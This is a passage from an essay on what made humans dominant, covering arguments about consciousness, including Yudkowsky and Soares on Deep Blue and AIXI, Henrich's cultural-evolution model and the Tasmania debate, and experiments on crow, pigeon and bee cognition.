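4. Nothing else could supply those abilities.

The first three premises would be enough to show that consciousness made humans dominant. The fourth leads to the stronger conclusion that dominance requires consciousness. None of the authors supports all four.

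| Author | What consciousness provides | Main gaps in the argument |
|---|---|---|
| Tulving | Preparation for an imagined future | Premise 1, because some animals may be aware of their own future; premise 4, because general knowledge might be enough for planning |
| Humphrey | Prediction of other people | Premise 1, because other social animals may introspect; premise 3, because the link to power over other species is indirect |
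| Baumeister and Masicampo | Ideas that people can connect and communicate | Premise 3, because it depends on how much culture contributed to dominance |
| Searle | Real motives | Premise 1, because other animals probably have motives; premise 4, because a machine might act as though it had them |
| Mogi | Practical solutions to some hard problems | Premise 1, because other animals may be conscious in the same way; premise 2, because he hasn't identified the problems |
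| VanRullen | Advanced abilities such as general reasoning | Premises 2 and 4, because he offers them only as possibilities |
| Vinding | Insight into ethics and experience | Premise 3, because dominance doesn't seem to require this insight |

The first premise is a problem for any version of the view that only contrasts conscious beings with unconscious ones. Tulving's version is stronger here because it names a specific kind of consciousness that other animals might lack.

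### Whether something else could do the same work

The AI researchers Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares reject the fourth premise in *Effectiveness, Consciousness, and AI Welfare*, a web supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They accept that the experience of self-awareness is a crucial part of human intelligence, but doubt that all intelligence requires it. They compare it to blood, which human arms need but robot arms do not.

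Yudkowsky and Soares give the example of Deep Blue, the computer that defeated the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. It could plan and make decisions within the game, apparently without feeling anything. They also compare thinking with sneezing. A body without a brain could in principle make all the movements of a sneeze if something sent the right signals to its muscles, so the parts that produce a sneeze are separate from the parts that feel it. They argue that the machinery that produces a thought is likewise separate from the machinery that produces the feeling of having it. A pocket calculator, for example, can do arithmetic without a mathematician's experience of doing it.

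Another example is AIXI, Marcus Hutter's mathematical description of an ideal decision-maker. AIXI considers every computer program that could have produced its observations so far. It gives shorter programs more weight, halving the weight for each extra binary digit. It uses each program to predict the results of each possible action, then combines these predictions to find the plan with the highest expected reward. It takes the first step of that plan, observes what happens and calculates again.

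None of these steps refers to experience or self-awareness, yet AIXI could in theory solve an enormous range of problems. Yudkowsky and Soares acknowledge that some of the programs AIXI considers would be detailed enough to describe whole universes, which might contain conscious observers. But these observers wouldn't be choosing AIXI's actions.

Their third argument comes from biology, where analogous structures do the same job in different animals but have different anatomical origins. Fireflies produce light by a chemical reaction in their own cells, while deep-sea anglerfish keep glowing bacteria in a small organ. Mammals chew with teeth, and birds grind food in a gizzard with swallowed stones. Yudkowsky and Soares infer that another kind of mind might have a different way of doing whatever consciousness does in humans.

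These examples cast doubt on the fourth premise without disproving it. Chess is a narrow task with fixed rules, so Deep Blue doesn't show that an unconscious system could have the breadth of ability that dominance seems to require. Large language models, which power today's chatbots, can do a much wider range of tasks, but they count against the premise only if they are unconscious. VanRullen thinks they are unconscious, but notes that the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton is certain they are conscious.

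AIXI has the necessary breadth but would need infinite computing power, so it is a poor answer to conscious supremacy, which is about what systems can do in a practical amount of time. Mogi already allows that an ordinary computer might simulate conscious computing in principle. Yudkowsky and Soares accept that something AIXI leaves out could make consciousness necessary for planning in the real world.

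The biological examples show that different parts can do the same job, but the parts may still work on the same principle. Bat wings evolved from the webbing of hands and bird wings from arms, yet both animals stay up by pushing air downwards. An aeroplane also depends on wings, though it has no feathers. Consciousness may be like feathers, which other minds could do without, or more like wings, in which case any system that did the same work might be conscious. The analogy doesn't show which comparison is right, because nobody knows exactly what consciousness contributes to human thought.

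The reply also does not show that consciousness was unimportant in human history. People may have begun to farm because they could imagine their own future, even if a machine might one day plan a harvest without any such awareness.

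## The view that culture and cooperation made humans dominant

The anthropologists Robert Boyd and Joseph Henrich and the ecologist Peter Richerson disagree with the cognitive niche hypothesis, which puts individual reasoning first. They argue that nobody is clever enough to invent, in one lifetime, everything that even a small band of hunter-gatherers needs to survive. People get most of it from others, who got it from earlier generations. *The human life history is adapted to exploit the adaptive advantages* describes the process as fairly weak individual intelligence at work across a whole population. Over generations, many people invent things and choose between ideas, and the results are far more sophisticated than a lone genius could manage, since even simple objects like paper clips and dinner forks went through a series of worse versions first.

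Many animals learn from one another's behaviour or from its products, which biologists call social learning. Cumulative culture consists of socially learned skills that improve over generations until no individual could have invented them alone. If human power rests on cumulative culture, people who haven't had the right skills passed down to them should struggle, however clever they are.

### Lost explorers and maize

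Henrich (2023), in *How Culture Made Us Uniquely Human*, illustrates this with an American expedition of 1854. Lieutenant Isaac Strain and his men set out across the Isthmus of Darien, in Panama, to look for a canal route. The party of 27 were experienced frontiersmen with ample supplies, and they ignored advice from the Cuna, who lived there. Soon they couldn't find food. When their fishhook broke they stopped catching fish, and they failed to make the hooks, spears, weirs and canoes that the Cuna made routinely. After the party split up, the groups tried to signal to one another with gunshots, but nobody heard them. The Cuna signalled with drums, whose low notes carry better through forest. The men made themselves ill on poisonous plants and animals, including a deadly toad. Most of them stayed alive by eating palm nuts, which damaged their teeth and gave them severe constipation. Six died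 of starvation or poisoning. A British survey team with Cuna guides and canoes rescued the other 21.

Strain's men had large brains, could talk to one another and cooperated well, yet they starved in a forest where the Cuna had prospered for centuries. Howler and spider monkeys lived there too, and Henrich thinks that even small-brained monkeys from another region would have outlasted the Americans. This is untested, and monkeys' bodies suit a diet of raw forest food, while Henrich himself argues that cooking led humans to evolve small stomachs, short colons and weak jaws. The Cuna are a better comparison because they had the same kind of body and brain as the Americans and differed mainly in what they had learned. Still, the men had to learn while they were hungry and lost, so their failure doesn't show what clever people could work out with a few years to spare. Such failures may also be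 overrepresented, because explorers who coped without local help make less memorable stories.

People can benefit from inherited knowledge without understanding it. Traditional recipes in the Americas call for wood ash in maize meal. The ash is alkaline and releases niacin, a vitamin the body can't otherwise get from maize. This prevents pellagra, a serious disease caused by a lack of niacin. When researchers asked people why they added the ash, they said it was just their custom and wasn't necessary.

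Bitter manioc, a root that contains cyanide, is an even harder case for individual reasoning. People make it edible by leaching and toasting it at length. Amounts of cyanide too small to taste do serious harm over the long term. An intelligent cook who skipped the last steps as an experiment would notice nothing wrong and might save a good deal of work, but her family's health would suffer years later. The Yanomamö hunters in Pinker's example used inference to overcome an armadillo's defences, but people preparing manioc can do better by trusting a recipe than by reasoning about it.

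A useful practice can spread without anyone understanding it if people are selective about whom they copy. If one family adds ash to its maize and stays healthier than its neighbours, neighbours who copy the family will pick up the ash along with habits that make no difference. Henrich cites evidence that infants, children and adults prefer to learn from people who are skilled, successful or prestigious. Learners also tend to follow the majority. They defer to good teachers in exchange for access to them, which gives skilled people a reason to let others watch them. The cooks consciously follow the recipe, but none of them needs to have thought about what the ash does. This counts somewhat against Baumeister and Masicampo's suggestion that people need conscious thought to share and build on ideas.

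### A model of how skills grow and decay

When people copy a skill, the copy is usually worse than the original, so skills could decay over generations. In *Demography and Cultural Evolution*, Henrich (2004) built a mathematical model to work out when a population can avoid this.

Suppose *N* people make fishing nets, some better than others, and every learner in the next generation tries to copy the best net-maker. Most learners do worse. The most common result falls short of the best net-maker's skill by α (alpha), which is large for skills that are hard to copy. Results also vary, and β (beta) measures how widely. A few learners, through a lucky mistake or an experiment, end up better than the person they copied.

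Henrich assumes that the results follow a Gumbel distribution, a lopsided bell curve with a long tail of unusually good results. The change in average skill then depends on two quantities:

1. The best of *N* people exceeds the average person by about β ln *N*, where ln is the natural logarithm. A larger group has a more outstanding best member, though each doubling of the group adds only the same fixed amount.
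2. The average copy falls short of the best person by α − 0.577β. This is a little less than α because the few very good copies pull the average up.

Average skill goes up by the first quantity and down by the second, so:

change in average skill = −α + β(0.577 + ln *N*)

Skill therefore grows only if the number of learners exceeds a threshold, *N*\* = exp(α/β − 0.577). The threshold is about 616 learners if α is seven times β, and about 4,550 if α is nine times β. The table shows the change in skill that the formula gives for two populations, in units of β.

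| | Easier skill (α/β = 7) | Harder skill (α/β = 9) |
|---|---|---|
| Learners needed for growth | 616 | 4,550 |
| Change per generation with 800 learners | +0.26 | −1.74 |
| Change per generation with 5,000 learners | +2.09 | +0.09 |

With 5,000 learners, both skills improve, though the harder one barely does. With 800, the easier skill still improves but the harder one decays. A wide spread of errors helps because if all learners made the same mistake, nobody would surpass the best person of the previous generation.

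The model also assumes that everyone has the same mental abilities. If it is right, two populations of equally intelligent people could end up with very different technology because one is larger, or because its members meet more people they can learn from.

### The dispute over Tasmania

Henrich applied the model to Tasmania. People walked there from mainland Australia about 34,000 years ago, and rising seas cut them off between 12,000 and 10,000 years ago. When Europeans arrived, the Tasmanians' entire toolkit had about 24 items. Aboriginal Australians across the strait had almost all of these and hundreds more, including boomerangs, spear-throwers, fishing nets and sewn bark canoes.

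Henrich argues that the Tasmanians had lost skills as well as missing out on new ones. At a site called Rocky Cape, archaeologists found one bone tool for every three stone tools from 7,000 years ago. By 4,000 years ago the ratio was one to 15, and bone tools disappeared from the record soon afterwards. Fish bones disappeared about 3,800 years ago, and early European visitors reported that the Tasmanians were disgusted by the idea of eating fish. Another archaeologist has suggested that the fish bones came from the stomachs of seals, but Henrich replies that his argument doesn't depend on fishing. Stone tools became somewhat finer over the same period.

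Henrich estimated *N* from the population of about 4,000 Tasmanians at European contact. He excluded children and assumed that men and women learned different skills, which left roughly 1,000 people, or 800 without the older ones. This estimate is above the threshold for the easier skill in the table and far below the threshold for the harder one, so the model could explain why stone tools improved while other skills vanished.

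The cold doesn't explain the difference well. Tierra del Fuego, at the tip of South America, is colder than Tasmania, and its people also lived on seals, birds and shellfish. But they had bows, nets, barbed fishing spears, sewn capes and good canoes. There were at least twice as many of them as there were Tasmanians, and they kept in touch with larger groups to the north.

The argument is weakened by the lack of any measurements of α or β for these skills, which Henrich hoped experimental archaeologists would provide. Small changes in the ratio of α to β have a large effect. Raising it from 7 to 8 raises the population threshold from 616 to about 1,670, so a skill that 800 people were improving would start to decay. Without independent measurements, the model could fit almost any mixture of gains and losses.

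Critics also object to the assumption that everyone copies the best person on the island. Henrich (2006) reports in *Understanding Cultural Evolutionary Models* that the anthropologist Dwight Read called it unrealistic and argued that local Tasmanian groups were isolated from one another. Henrich replied that the assumption makes his conclusion harder to reach, because if learners could only find the best person nearby, the effective population would be even smaller and skills would decay faster. He also pointed to signs of contact between groups. Hunting with dogs spread quickly across Tasmania after Europeans introduced them, and people along the western and northern coasts used stone from a single quarry.

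Vaesen, Collard and colleagues made the same objection using simulations in *Population size does not explain past changes in cultural complexity* (2016). When learners copied only a parent of the same sex, or only the most common behaviour, population size had no effect on skill. They also cited field studies in which children in small-scale societies learn mainly from their parents. Henrich, Boyd and colleagues replied in *Understanding cumulative cultural evolution* that those studies fit a two-stage process, in which children first learn from their parents and later switch to learning from someone else if they see that person do better. The Aka, a foraging people of central Africa, learn from great hunters in this way.

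Henrich's original model already allowed for learning from parents. If only a fraction *p* of learning comes from the best person and the rest comes from parents, his formula gives a change in skill *p* times as large, and the number of learners needed to keep skills stays the same. Population size then matters as long as some learners learn from someone other than their parents, which is a modest requirement. The formula assumes that children who copy their parents lose no skill on average. If they also copied imperfectly, a population would need even more learners to keep its skills.

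The reply is less successful on Tasmania. According to Vaesen and colleagues, bone points are the only artefacts that the Tasmanians are known to have stopped making, and they were easy to make by breaking a long bone and rubbing the end on something rough. The Tasmanians went on making woven baskets, bark canoes, waterproof shelters and shell necklaces, which all seem harder to learn. Under the model, the harder skills should have disappeared first. Henrich and colleagues left the Tasmanian evidence for a separate paper and said that little in the theory depends on one example.

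Studies of other societies have had mixed results. Vaesen and colleagues counted eight that tested population size alongside another possible cause, such as the risk of food running out, and only two supported the prediction. *Population Size and Cultural Evolution in Nonindustrial Food-Producing Societies* (Collard, Ruttle and colleagues, 2013) found that, among 40 farming and herding groups, larger populations had richer and more complex toolkits. But *Expanding the causal menu* reports that in surveys of hunter-gatherers, risk has predicted toolkits better than population density has.

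Henrich and colleagues object that many of these studies used census figures, whereas the model concerns the number of people who share information. A small group that trades with many neighbours may have many people to learn from. The objection is fair, but it leaves the prediction largely untested until researchers measure those contacts. Henrich and colleagues also point to laboratory experiments in which larger or better connected groups built up more skill.

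People can depend on inherited skills whether or not population size determines how fast those skills grow. The Cuna knew how to live in the Darien, for example, and Strain's men didn't. Tool complexity is also different from dominance. The Tasmanians kept hunting seals and wallabies with clubs and one-piece spears, so a group could lose many of its tools and still have much of its power over other animals.

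### Better tools and new principles

In Henrich's model, skill is a single number that can rise without limit, and learners may improve on it by luck alone. But any particular kind of tool can only be improved up to a point. *Human cumulative culture and the exploitation of natural phenomena* (Derex, 2022) therefore distinguishes two types of cumulative culture. In Type I, people improve a tool that works on a given principle. In Type II, they make use of a natural phenomenon for the first time, such as the hardening of wood by heat.

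Some chimpanzees bite the ends of branches into crude spears for hunting bushbabies. If they needed sharper spears, they could develop better ways of biting and pass them on, but biting crushes and dampens the fibres, which would limit the sharpness however skilled they became. A stone flake could cut the fibres cleanly and make a much sharper point. With further sharpening, the point would eventually become too fragile, and heating the wood could then strengthen it. Each new phenomenon, such as cutting or heating, allows another round of gradual improvement.

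Type I doesn't seem to require much understanding. In one experiment, researchers released homing pigeons in pairs and repeatedly replaced the more experienced bird with a naive one. Over these generations the pairs found increasingly direct routes home and did better than pairs that stayed together, though the routes could not improve beyond a straight line. In a human example, the sound holes of the violin and its ancestors changed over several centuries from circles to the modern f-shape, which doubled the efficiency with which the air inside resonates. The rate of change is consistent with makers copying imperfectly and keeping the instruments that sounded more powerful, though Derex doesn't rule out deliberate experiments.

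Chance and reward can also produce some Type II discoveries. An animal that happens to crack a nut with a stone gets to eat the nut, so it has a reason to do it again. Phenomena that are useless alone are harder to exploit this way. Anyone who plays with a springy branch can discover that it snaps back, but this brings no food. To make a bow, a person has to see that the spring could throw something, then spend time combining it with a string and a projectile before getting any benefit. Derex suggests that this takes causal reasoning, the ability to think of an object as a means to a future end, and perhaps mental time travel, which is close to the awareness of one's own future that Tulving emphasised.

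This gives individual intelligence a larger part than the maize recipe suggests, as Tooby and DeVore would expect. But the evidence that Type II *needs* causal understanding is mostly an argument about what chance could plausibly produce. The ash in maize is hard to reconcile with that claim, because it exploits a chemical effect that its users didn't know about, and its main benefit is the absence of a disease. Understanding can also come afterwards. Engineers had working steam engines before physicists understood thermodynamics, as Henrich notes, and that understanding then helped improve the engines.

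Reasoning doesn't guarantee discoveries either. Derex cites the observation that Aboriginal Australians never developed bows, spring traps or stringed instruments, all of which depend on stored elastic energy. They were as capable of causal reasoning as anyone else. The principles a society discovers seem to depend partly on what its members already make and do. People who keep fires burning, for example, have many chances to notice that heat softens food, hardens wood and turns some substances into glue.

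### Cooperation among strangers

Sharing knowledge and working together are different things. Strain's men cooperated well but didn't know how to feed themselves. Farmers in a valley might all know how to build a dam but never build it because each waits for the others to do the digging. Cooperation adds to human power over other species even when it adds nothing to knowledge. For example, a whaling fleet needs shipwrights, sailors, investors and people to buy the oil, most of whom never meet.

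Humans have probably cooperated outside the family for a long time. Migliano and Vinicius (2022) point out in *The origins of human cumulative culture* that hunter-gatherers live and work with many people who aren't their relatives, and often move between camps. Moving between camps would also have helped culture accumulate, since someone who visits several camps can learn from more people.

Cooperation on a much larger scale is recent. *Trust and Cooperation* attributes the dramatic changes in society over the last 10,000 years partly to changes in the nature and scope of cooperation, and argues that they were too fast for genetic evolution to explain. If so, people learned to cooperate in large groups, and the norms and laws that make this possible are products of culture. Large groups can produce things that small ones can't. Derex cites a study that found the average number of people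 who worked on a Hollywood film grew from about eight in the 1910s to about 604 in the 2000s.

The historian Yuval Noah Harari argues in his book *Sapiens* that humans became dominant mainly because they cooperate on a large scale. He argues that one human is not so different from one chimpanzee, but that a thousand humans can organise themselves in ways that a thousand chimpanzees can't. Ants and bees also cooperate in large numbers, but rigidly, while wolves and chimpanzees cooperate flexibly, but only with a few individuals they know well. In Harari's view, humans can cooperate flexibly in large numbers because they believe in the same fictions, such as gods, nations, money and companies. Two strangers can trade, for example, because both believe in the value of a coin.

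Harari's account explains modern human power better than it explains how that power began. Humans spread across the world, and large animals began to disappear, long before there were cities or states. A few dozen people who know each other can hunt a large animal without a common myth. Harari dates the ability to share fictions to about 70,000 years ago, which might be early enough to explain these changes, but there is little direct evidence of what people believed then or how many of them cooperated. It is also doubtful that large-scale cooperation depends on fiction. A trader may accept a coin because she expects the next person to accept it, and conscripts may obey because they fear punishment. Even if shared beliefs are essential, the account still needs to explain why only humans can form them, and the answer would probably involve language and imagination, which belong to individual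 minds.

### Whether culture is a rival to intelligence

The culture explanation as a whole has the same problem. Chimpanzees have traditions, but Stewart-Williams writes in *How Culture Makes Us Smarter* that they fished for termites with twigs ten thousand years ago and still do, while humans went from stone tools to spacecraft. Something about human brains must allow people to copy, teach and speak well enough for knowledge to build up. If those abilities count as intelligence, intelligence made humans dominant through culture.

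Henrich resists this conclusion by arguing that human intelligence is largely a result of culture. He proposes that a change in ecological conditions well over a million years ago allowed cumulative culture to begin among ancestral primates, without any special genetic change beforehand. As useful knowledge accumulated, individuals who could absorb more of it had an advantage, and natural selection favoured larger brains.

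Others think a general improvement in intelligence came first. *The Cultural Evolution of Cultural Evolution* (Birch and Heyes, 2020) suggests that genetic evolution gave early humans better working memory, self-control and associative learning, which helped them find food in a changing climate. People then developed better ways of learning from one another and passed these on too. For example, a child might learn from her parents to watch whoever makes the most symmetrical stone tools. Birch and Heyes think children may learn to imitate, and even to work out what others are thinking, from other people rather than inherit these skills genetically. They present this as a hypothesis for further research, and much of it concerns events that left few traces.

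Some individual ability probably has to come first on either account, because copying others who know nothing is useless. In the computer models in *Representational capacity shapes both the “whether” and “how” of social learning*, social learning takes hold reliably only among agents of intermediate ability, because less capable agents give one another poor information and very capable ones can manage alone.

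Culture also makes individuals cleverer. Stewart-Williams calls words, probability theory and cost-benefit analysis "mind tools", which people inherit and then think with. He gives the example of Roman numerals, which make it hard to multiply X by MCMLX on paper. Modern notation makes the same calculation easy for a child. Europeans who used Roman numerals could still calculate with an abacus, so he goes too far in claiming that they couldn't multiply or divide at all. But a person who has learned modern notation can solve more problems, and an intelligence test would measure some of the difference. By Legg and Hutter's definition she is more intelligent, even though her brain is no better than her ancestors'.

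The two explanations overlap but are distinct. Individual intelligence is needed to explain why humans rather than chimpanzees built up so much knowledge. It explains much less of the enormous growth in human power over the last ten thousand years, because people's inherited abilities can't have changed nearly as much as their technology and institutions did. Culture and cooperation explain that growth better.

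The two accounts still differ on which abilities set early humans apart. Tooby and DeVore would expect people to be far better than apes at working out causes for themselves. Henrich would expect people to differ from apes most in learning from others, and less in solving unfamiliar problems alone. Tests on apes and on children too young to have absorbed much culture can help decide between these views.

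## How animals solve problems, recognise patterns and assess their surroundings

If individual intelligence made humans dominant, other animals should do worse at demanding mental tasks. Researchers have given such tasks to many species, and some do very well. Crows fetch one tool to get another, pigeons sort images of breast tissue, and swarms of honeybees usually pick the best of several nest sites. Critics often reply that these animals have only learned which actions bring rewards. The dispute matters for the cognitive niche hypothesis, which attributes human power to an unusual ability to work out cause and effect in unfamiliar situations.

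### Tools and plans in crows

New Caledonian crows make tools in the wild. They probe for food with sticks, stems and grass, and cut tools from the stiff leaves of pandanus, a palm-like plant. *Old and New Approaches to Animal Cognition* reports that the shapes of the pandanus tools differ between populations and between individual birds. The crows may get a large part of their daily calories by using tools (Jacobs, von Bayern and Osvath, 2016, *A novel tool-use mode in animals*).

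A crow that makes a tool hasn't necessarily thought ahead, because it may have inherited part of the habit and learned the rest through practice. Tasks with several steps are a better test. Wimpenny, Weir and colleagues (2009), in *Cognitive Processes Associated with Sequential Tool Use in New Caledonian Crows*, gave seven captive crows tasks that required up to three tools in sequence. They warned that several mental processes could produce this behaviour. If everything is in view, for example, a crow can complete the steps without planning ahead. It sees a stick that has been useful before, gets it, and only then turns to the food.

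In *New Caledonian Crows Use Mental Representations to Solve Metatool Problems*, Gruber, Schiestl and colleagues (2019) used a wooden screen so that crows could not see one step of a problem from another. In the stick problem, a crow began with a short stick. Two compartments each contained a tube, one with a stone inside and the other with a long stick. A third held meat on a platform that collapsed only when the crow dropped a stone on it. The crow had to use its short stick to get the stone, ignore the long stick and take the stone to the platform. Eleven of the 14 crows eventually managed this in at least 16 of 20 trials, and one bird, Saturn, made no mistakes in 20 trials. Only four birds mastered the reverse problem, in which they began with a stone and needed a stick.

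A second experiment mixed in trials where the crow could take its stone straight to the food, so fetching another tool was unnecessary. Four of the eight birds passed, but Saturn failed. In the third experiment, both hidden devices held the same kind of tool, but the crow could open only one of them with the tool it had. All three birds that took this test chose correctly in at least 16 of their first 20 trials with a stick, but only one mastered the version with a stone.

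Gruber and colleagues call their results conclusive evidence that birds can plan several steps ahead while using tools, and a review of bird cognition, *Macphail's Null Hypothesis of Vertebrate Intelligence*, accepts this. But *Sequences and animal intelligence* (Lind and Jon-And, 2025) describes how animals could learn long sequences of actions without planning. A gull that finds crisps in a bag comes to value the sight of a bag, and then learns to do whatever leads to one. In this process, which psychologists call chaining, value spreads backwards from the food one step at a time. Computer models that store only the values of things and actions can reproduce how animals learn some sequences of tool use and apparent planning.

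On this account, a crow fetches the stone because stones have led to meat. The crows had many chances to learn this, making about 31 errors on average in the later stage of training before they could choose reliably between tools in different compartments. But chaining doesn't easily explain how a bird could go to the right hidden compartment without looking first. In 2018 the researchers counted a trial as wrong if a bird holding a tool inspected a device without using it, so the successful birds probably remembered what was where. The experiment is good evidence that crows can act on memories of hidden objects, but weaker evidence that they imagine the whole sequence in advance. Gruber and colleagues don't know whether the birds represent their full route or only the main decision points.

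### Stones and water

In one of Aesop's fables, a thirsty crow drops stones into a pitcher until the water rises high enough to drink. Researchers use a version of this task to test causal understanding, with meat floating on a cork in a tube, just out of reach. Jelbert, Taylor and colleagues (2014), in *Using the Aesop's Fable Paradigm to Investigate Causal Understanding of Water Displacement*, tested six wild-caught New Caledonian crows. They first trained the birds to drop stones down a dry tube, then gave them choices between tubes or objects. Later that year, Logan, Jelbert and colleagues (2014), in *Modifications to the Aesop's Fable Paradigm Change New Caledonian Crow Performances*, repeated the choices with eight new crows and added several controls. Some birds dropped out of each study. The table shows how often the crows chose correctly, where chance is about 50 per cent.

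| Correct choice | Jelbert and colleagues | Logan and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Water rather than sand | 76% | 74% |
| Sinking objects rather than floating ones | 88% | 85% |
| Solid objects rather than hollow ones | 89% | 95% |
| Narrow tube rather than wide, with equal water levels | 39% | 64% |
| Wide tube rather than narrow, when the narrow tube has too little water | 87% | 79% |
| Tube with a hidden connection to the food | 49% | 47% |
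| Tube with a visible connection to the food | not tested | 44% |

The 39 per cent for narrow tubes is misleading. Jelbert and colleagues gave the birds 12 objects, enough to get the food from either tube, although a bird that started with the wide tube needed about seven instead of two. The crows showed no clear preference on the first drop of each trial. Logan and colleagues supplied only four objects, too few for the wide tube, and four of six crows came to prefer the narrow one. Three of these then switched to the wide tube when the water in the narrow one was too low. The earlier failure apparently had more to do with motivation than ability.

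The task with a hidden connection is harder to interpret. The food floated in a tube too thin for stones, and the crow could drop stones into either of two wider tubes, one of which joined the thin tube under the table. All four crows that Jelbert and colleagues tested failed. The researchers suggested that the failure might be a sign of causal understanding. A bird that only learned which actions bring food should have learned which coloured tube to use, but a bird with some idea of how water works might be confused when a stone in one tube raised the water in another. The researchers also acknowledged more ordinary explanations, such as the difficulty of watching two places at once.

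When Logan and colleagues moved the tubes further apart, one bird, Kitty, learned to choose correctly. They then removed the colours and exposed the connecting pipe, and all five birds failed, including Kitty. She had probably learned which colour to choose without understanding the connection between the tubes.

Another control casts doubt on one of the crows' best results, their choice of solid over hollow objects in the water task. Logan and colleagues offered them solid and hollow objects of equal weight in a task without water, where either would make a platform tip. The crows still dropped solid objects 95 per cent of the time. They may like handling things that resemble stones, in which case their choice in the water task shows little about what they understand. A later study, *Performance in Object-Choice Aesop's Fable Tasks Are Influenced by Object Biases*, found a similar bias in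 crows but not in children.

Learning during the test explains much of what remains. *Meta-analytic techniques reveal that corvid causal reasoning in the Aesop's Fable paradigm* (Hennefield, Hwang and colleagues, 2018) pooled the experiments on crows, rooks and jays. The birds learned from actions that worked but not from actions that failed, and they didn't carry that learning from one water task to the next. A bird that understood why stones raise water should have found each new version easier. An earlier re-analysis by Ghirlanda and Lind reached a similar conclusion. According to dvm360's *Aesop's Fable Experiments Shed Light on How Birds Learn*, 11 of 33 experiments seemed to show causal understanding at the group level, though trial and error could also explain all of them.

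The crows' first choices are the best evidence that they didn't solve these tasks by learning alone. In Logan and colleagues' study, 15 of 17 first choices were correct when the crows chose between water and sand or between the two kinds of object, but only five of ten were correct when tube width mattered. A preference for stone-like objects might explain many of the 15. The crows learned quickly, but these tasks don't establish that they understood displacement.

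### Sudden solutions

Some animals seem to solve a problem all at once. The psychologist Wolfgang Köhler hung a banana out of reach of a group of chimpanzees. Most of them kept grasping at it, but one called Sultan dragged crates underneath, stacked them and climbed up. Köhler attributed this to insight, a sudden understanding of how the parts of a problem fit together.

In a string-pulling task, a bird on a perch sees meat hanging from a string and has to pull up a length of string, stand on it and pull again to reach the meat. Taylor, Medina and colleagues (2010), in *An Investigation into the Cognition Behind Spontaneous String Pulling*, gave this task to four New Caledonian crows, and three succeeded on the first trial. Other researchers had claimed that such birds must imagine the solution before they act.

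Taylor and colleagues suspected a simpler process, in which seeing the meat come closer with each pull encourages the bird to continue, without any plan. To test this, they hung the string through a small hole in a board, so that a crow could see the meat only from directly above. If the four experienced crows understood the task, they should still have managed easily, but they made ten times as many errors and stepped on the string after only 56 per cent of pulls, down from 96 per cent. Only one of four inexperienced crows solved the hidden version, and she improved gradually. When the researchers added a mirror that showed the meat from the side, two of four other inexperienced crows succeeded. In a further test with two crossed strings, the crows chose the string attached to the meat no more often than expected by chance.

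These groups were very small. With four birds, the statistical test can't give a probability below one in 16, even if every bird gets worse, and that doesn't meet the usual standard of one in 20. An explanation based on learning from feedback also needs a reason why canaries and greenfinches fail at ordinary string-pulling, since they can learn from rewards too. Taylor and colleagues suggest that crows and parrots, which have larger forebrains, more quickly connect what they do with what they see.

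Robert Epstein and colleagues (1984) reproduced something close to Sultan's performance in pigeons. *Pigeons, portals, and Pacman* (Rodrigues, Kirkman and colleagues, 2026) describes the experiment. The experimenters taught the birds to climb on a fixed box and peck a toy banana and, in separate sessions, to push a movable box towards a green spot on the wall. Finally, with no spot on the wall, the birds faced a movable box and a banana out of reach. They looked from one to the other, and within a couple of minutes they pushed the box under the banana, climbed up and pecked.

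Each pigeon had learned the parts of the sequence but not the whole. Epstein argued that the birds treated the banana as they had treated the spot, and that each completed action then created the conditions that prompted the next. A later experiment by Luciano supports this. She trained two pigeons to push the box *away* from the spot. In the final test, one pushed it away from the banana and the other didn't push it at all. Birds that understood why the box was useful should have pushed it towards the banana whatever their training.

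Rodrigues and colleagues adapted the task to a touchscreen, where pigeons steer a Pac-Man figure around barriers and through portals. This gives a full record of what each bird has learned and done. They report that some birds combined separately trained skills in new puzzles, though only three of the eight pigeons reached the tests. The finding strengthens the case that new combinations of old habits can look like sudden understanding, but it doesn't prove that every sudden solution comes about this way.

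Researchers also disagree about what insight means. *The irreconcilability of insight* collects definitions from many studies, some of which define it as building mental scenarios and others as spontaneously joining behaviours the animal has already learned. Epstein's pigeons meet the second definition but not necessarily the first. Looking for errors is more informative. In *How Insightful Is 'Insight'?*, Neilands, Jelbert and colleagues (2016) found that crows that spontaneously dropped objects onto a platform to release food ignored the objects' weight, although only a heavy one would work. The crows apparently didn't understand the force that made the action work.

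### Sorting images and matching colours

Animals sometimes recognise patterns almost as well as human experts. Levenson, Krupinski and colleagues (2015), in *Pigeons (Columba livia) as Trainable Observers of Pathology and Radiology Breast Cancer*, trained pigeons to sort microscope images of breast tissue into benign and malignant. Each bird pecked an image, then a blue or yellow button, and received food if its answer was right. The first four birds went from 50 per cent correct, which is chance, to about 85 per cent in 15 days.

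Pigeons can remember more than 1,800 pictures, so the birds could have memorised the answers. To check, the researchers mixed in new images and rewarded either answer, so that the birds couldn't learn from the test. The pigeons got 85 per cent of the new images and 87 per cent of the familiar ones right. The malignant samples also tended to be darker, so the researchers trained four other pigeons on images with a single hue and evened-out brightness. These birds still beat chance on new images but did worse than the birds that saw full colour. Colour and brightness therefore explain some of the success, but texture or shape must explain the rest.

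The researchers also combined the judgements of four birds. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, individual birds scored between 0.73 and 0.85 at separating the two kinds of tissue, and the group scored 0.99. The test included images that the birds had trained on, so the group might do less well on tissue from new patients.

X-ray images were harder. Four pigeons learned to spot tiny calcium deposits, which can be a sign of cancer, and over several days of testing they got 72 per cent of new images right. Radiologists who saw the same cases correctly identified 70 per cent of those with deposits and 97 per cent of those without, but they had to search whole X-rays and the pigeons saw only small cropped areas. Four pigeons also tried to tell benign from malignant lumps, which is difficult even for specialists. After 80 days of training, two of them got about 80 per cent of the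 familiar images right, but all four failed on new ones because they had memorised the pictures without learning what distinguished the two kinds of lump.

Honeybees can judge whether two things are the same, which seems more abstract than recognising a particular image. In *The concepts of 'sameness' and 'difference' in an insect* (2001), Giurfa and colleagues trained bees to find sugar water in a Y-shaped maze by choosing the arm with the same colour they had seen at the entrance, either blue or yellow. These bees then matched striped patterns without further training, and bees that had learned to match smells could match colours. Other bees learned to choose the arm that was different from the entrance.

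Bees can apply the rule to new things and even to a different sense, which suggests a concept of sameness, but they may need only to recognise what is familiar. *Abstract concept learning in a simple neural network inspired by the insect brain* (Cope and colleagues, 2018) describes a model whose cells respond more weakly to something they have just responded to. The network can therefore learn to head for whatever produces the weaker response, which will be the matching option whether it is a colour or a pattern.

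### Memory for numerals and sequences

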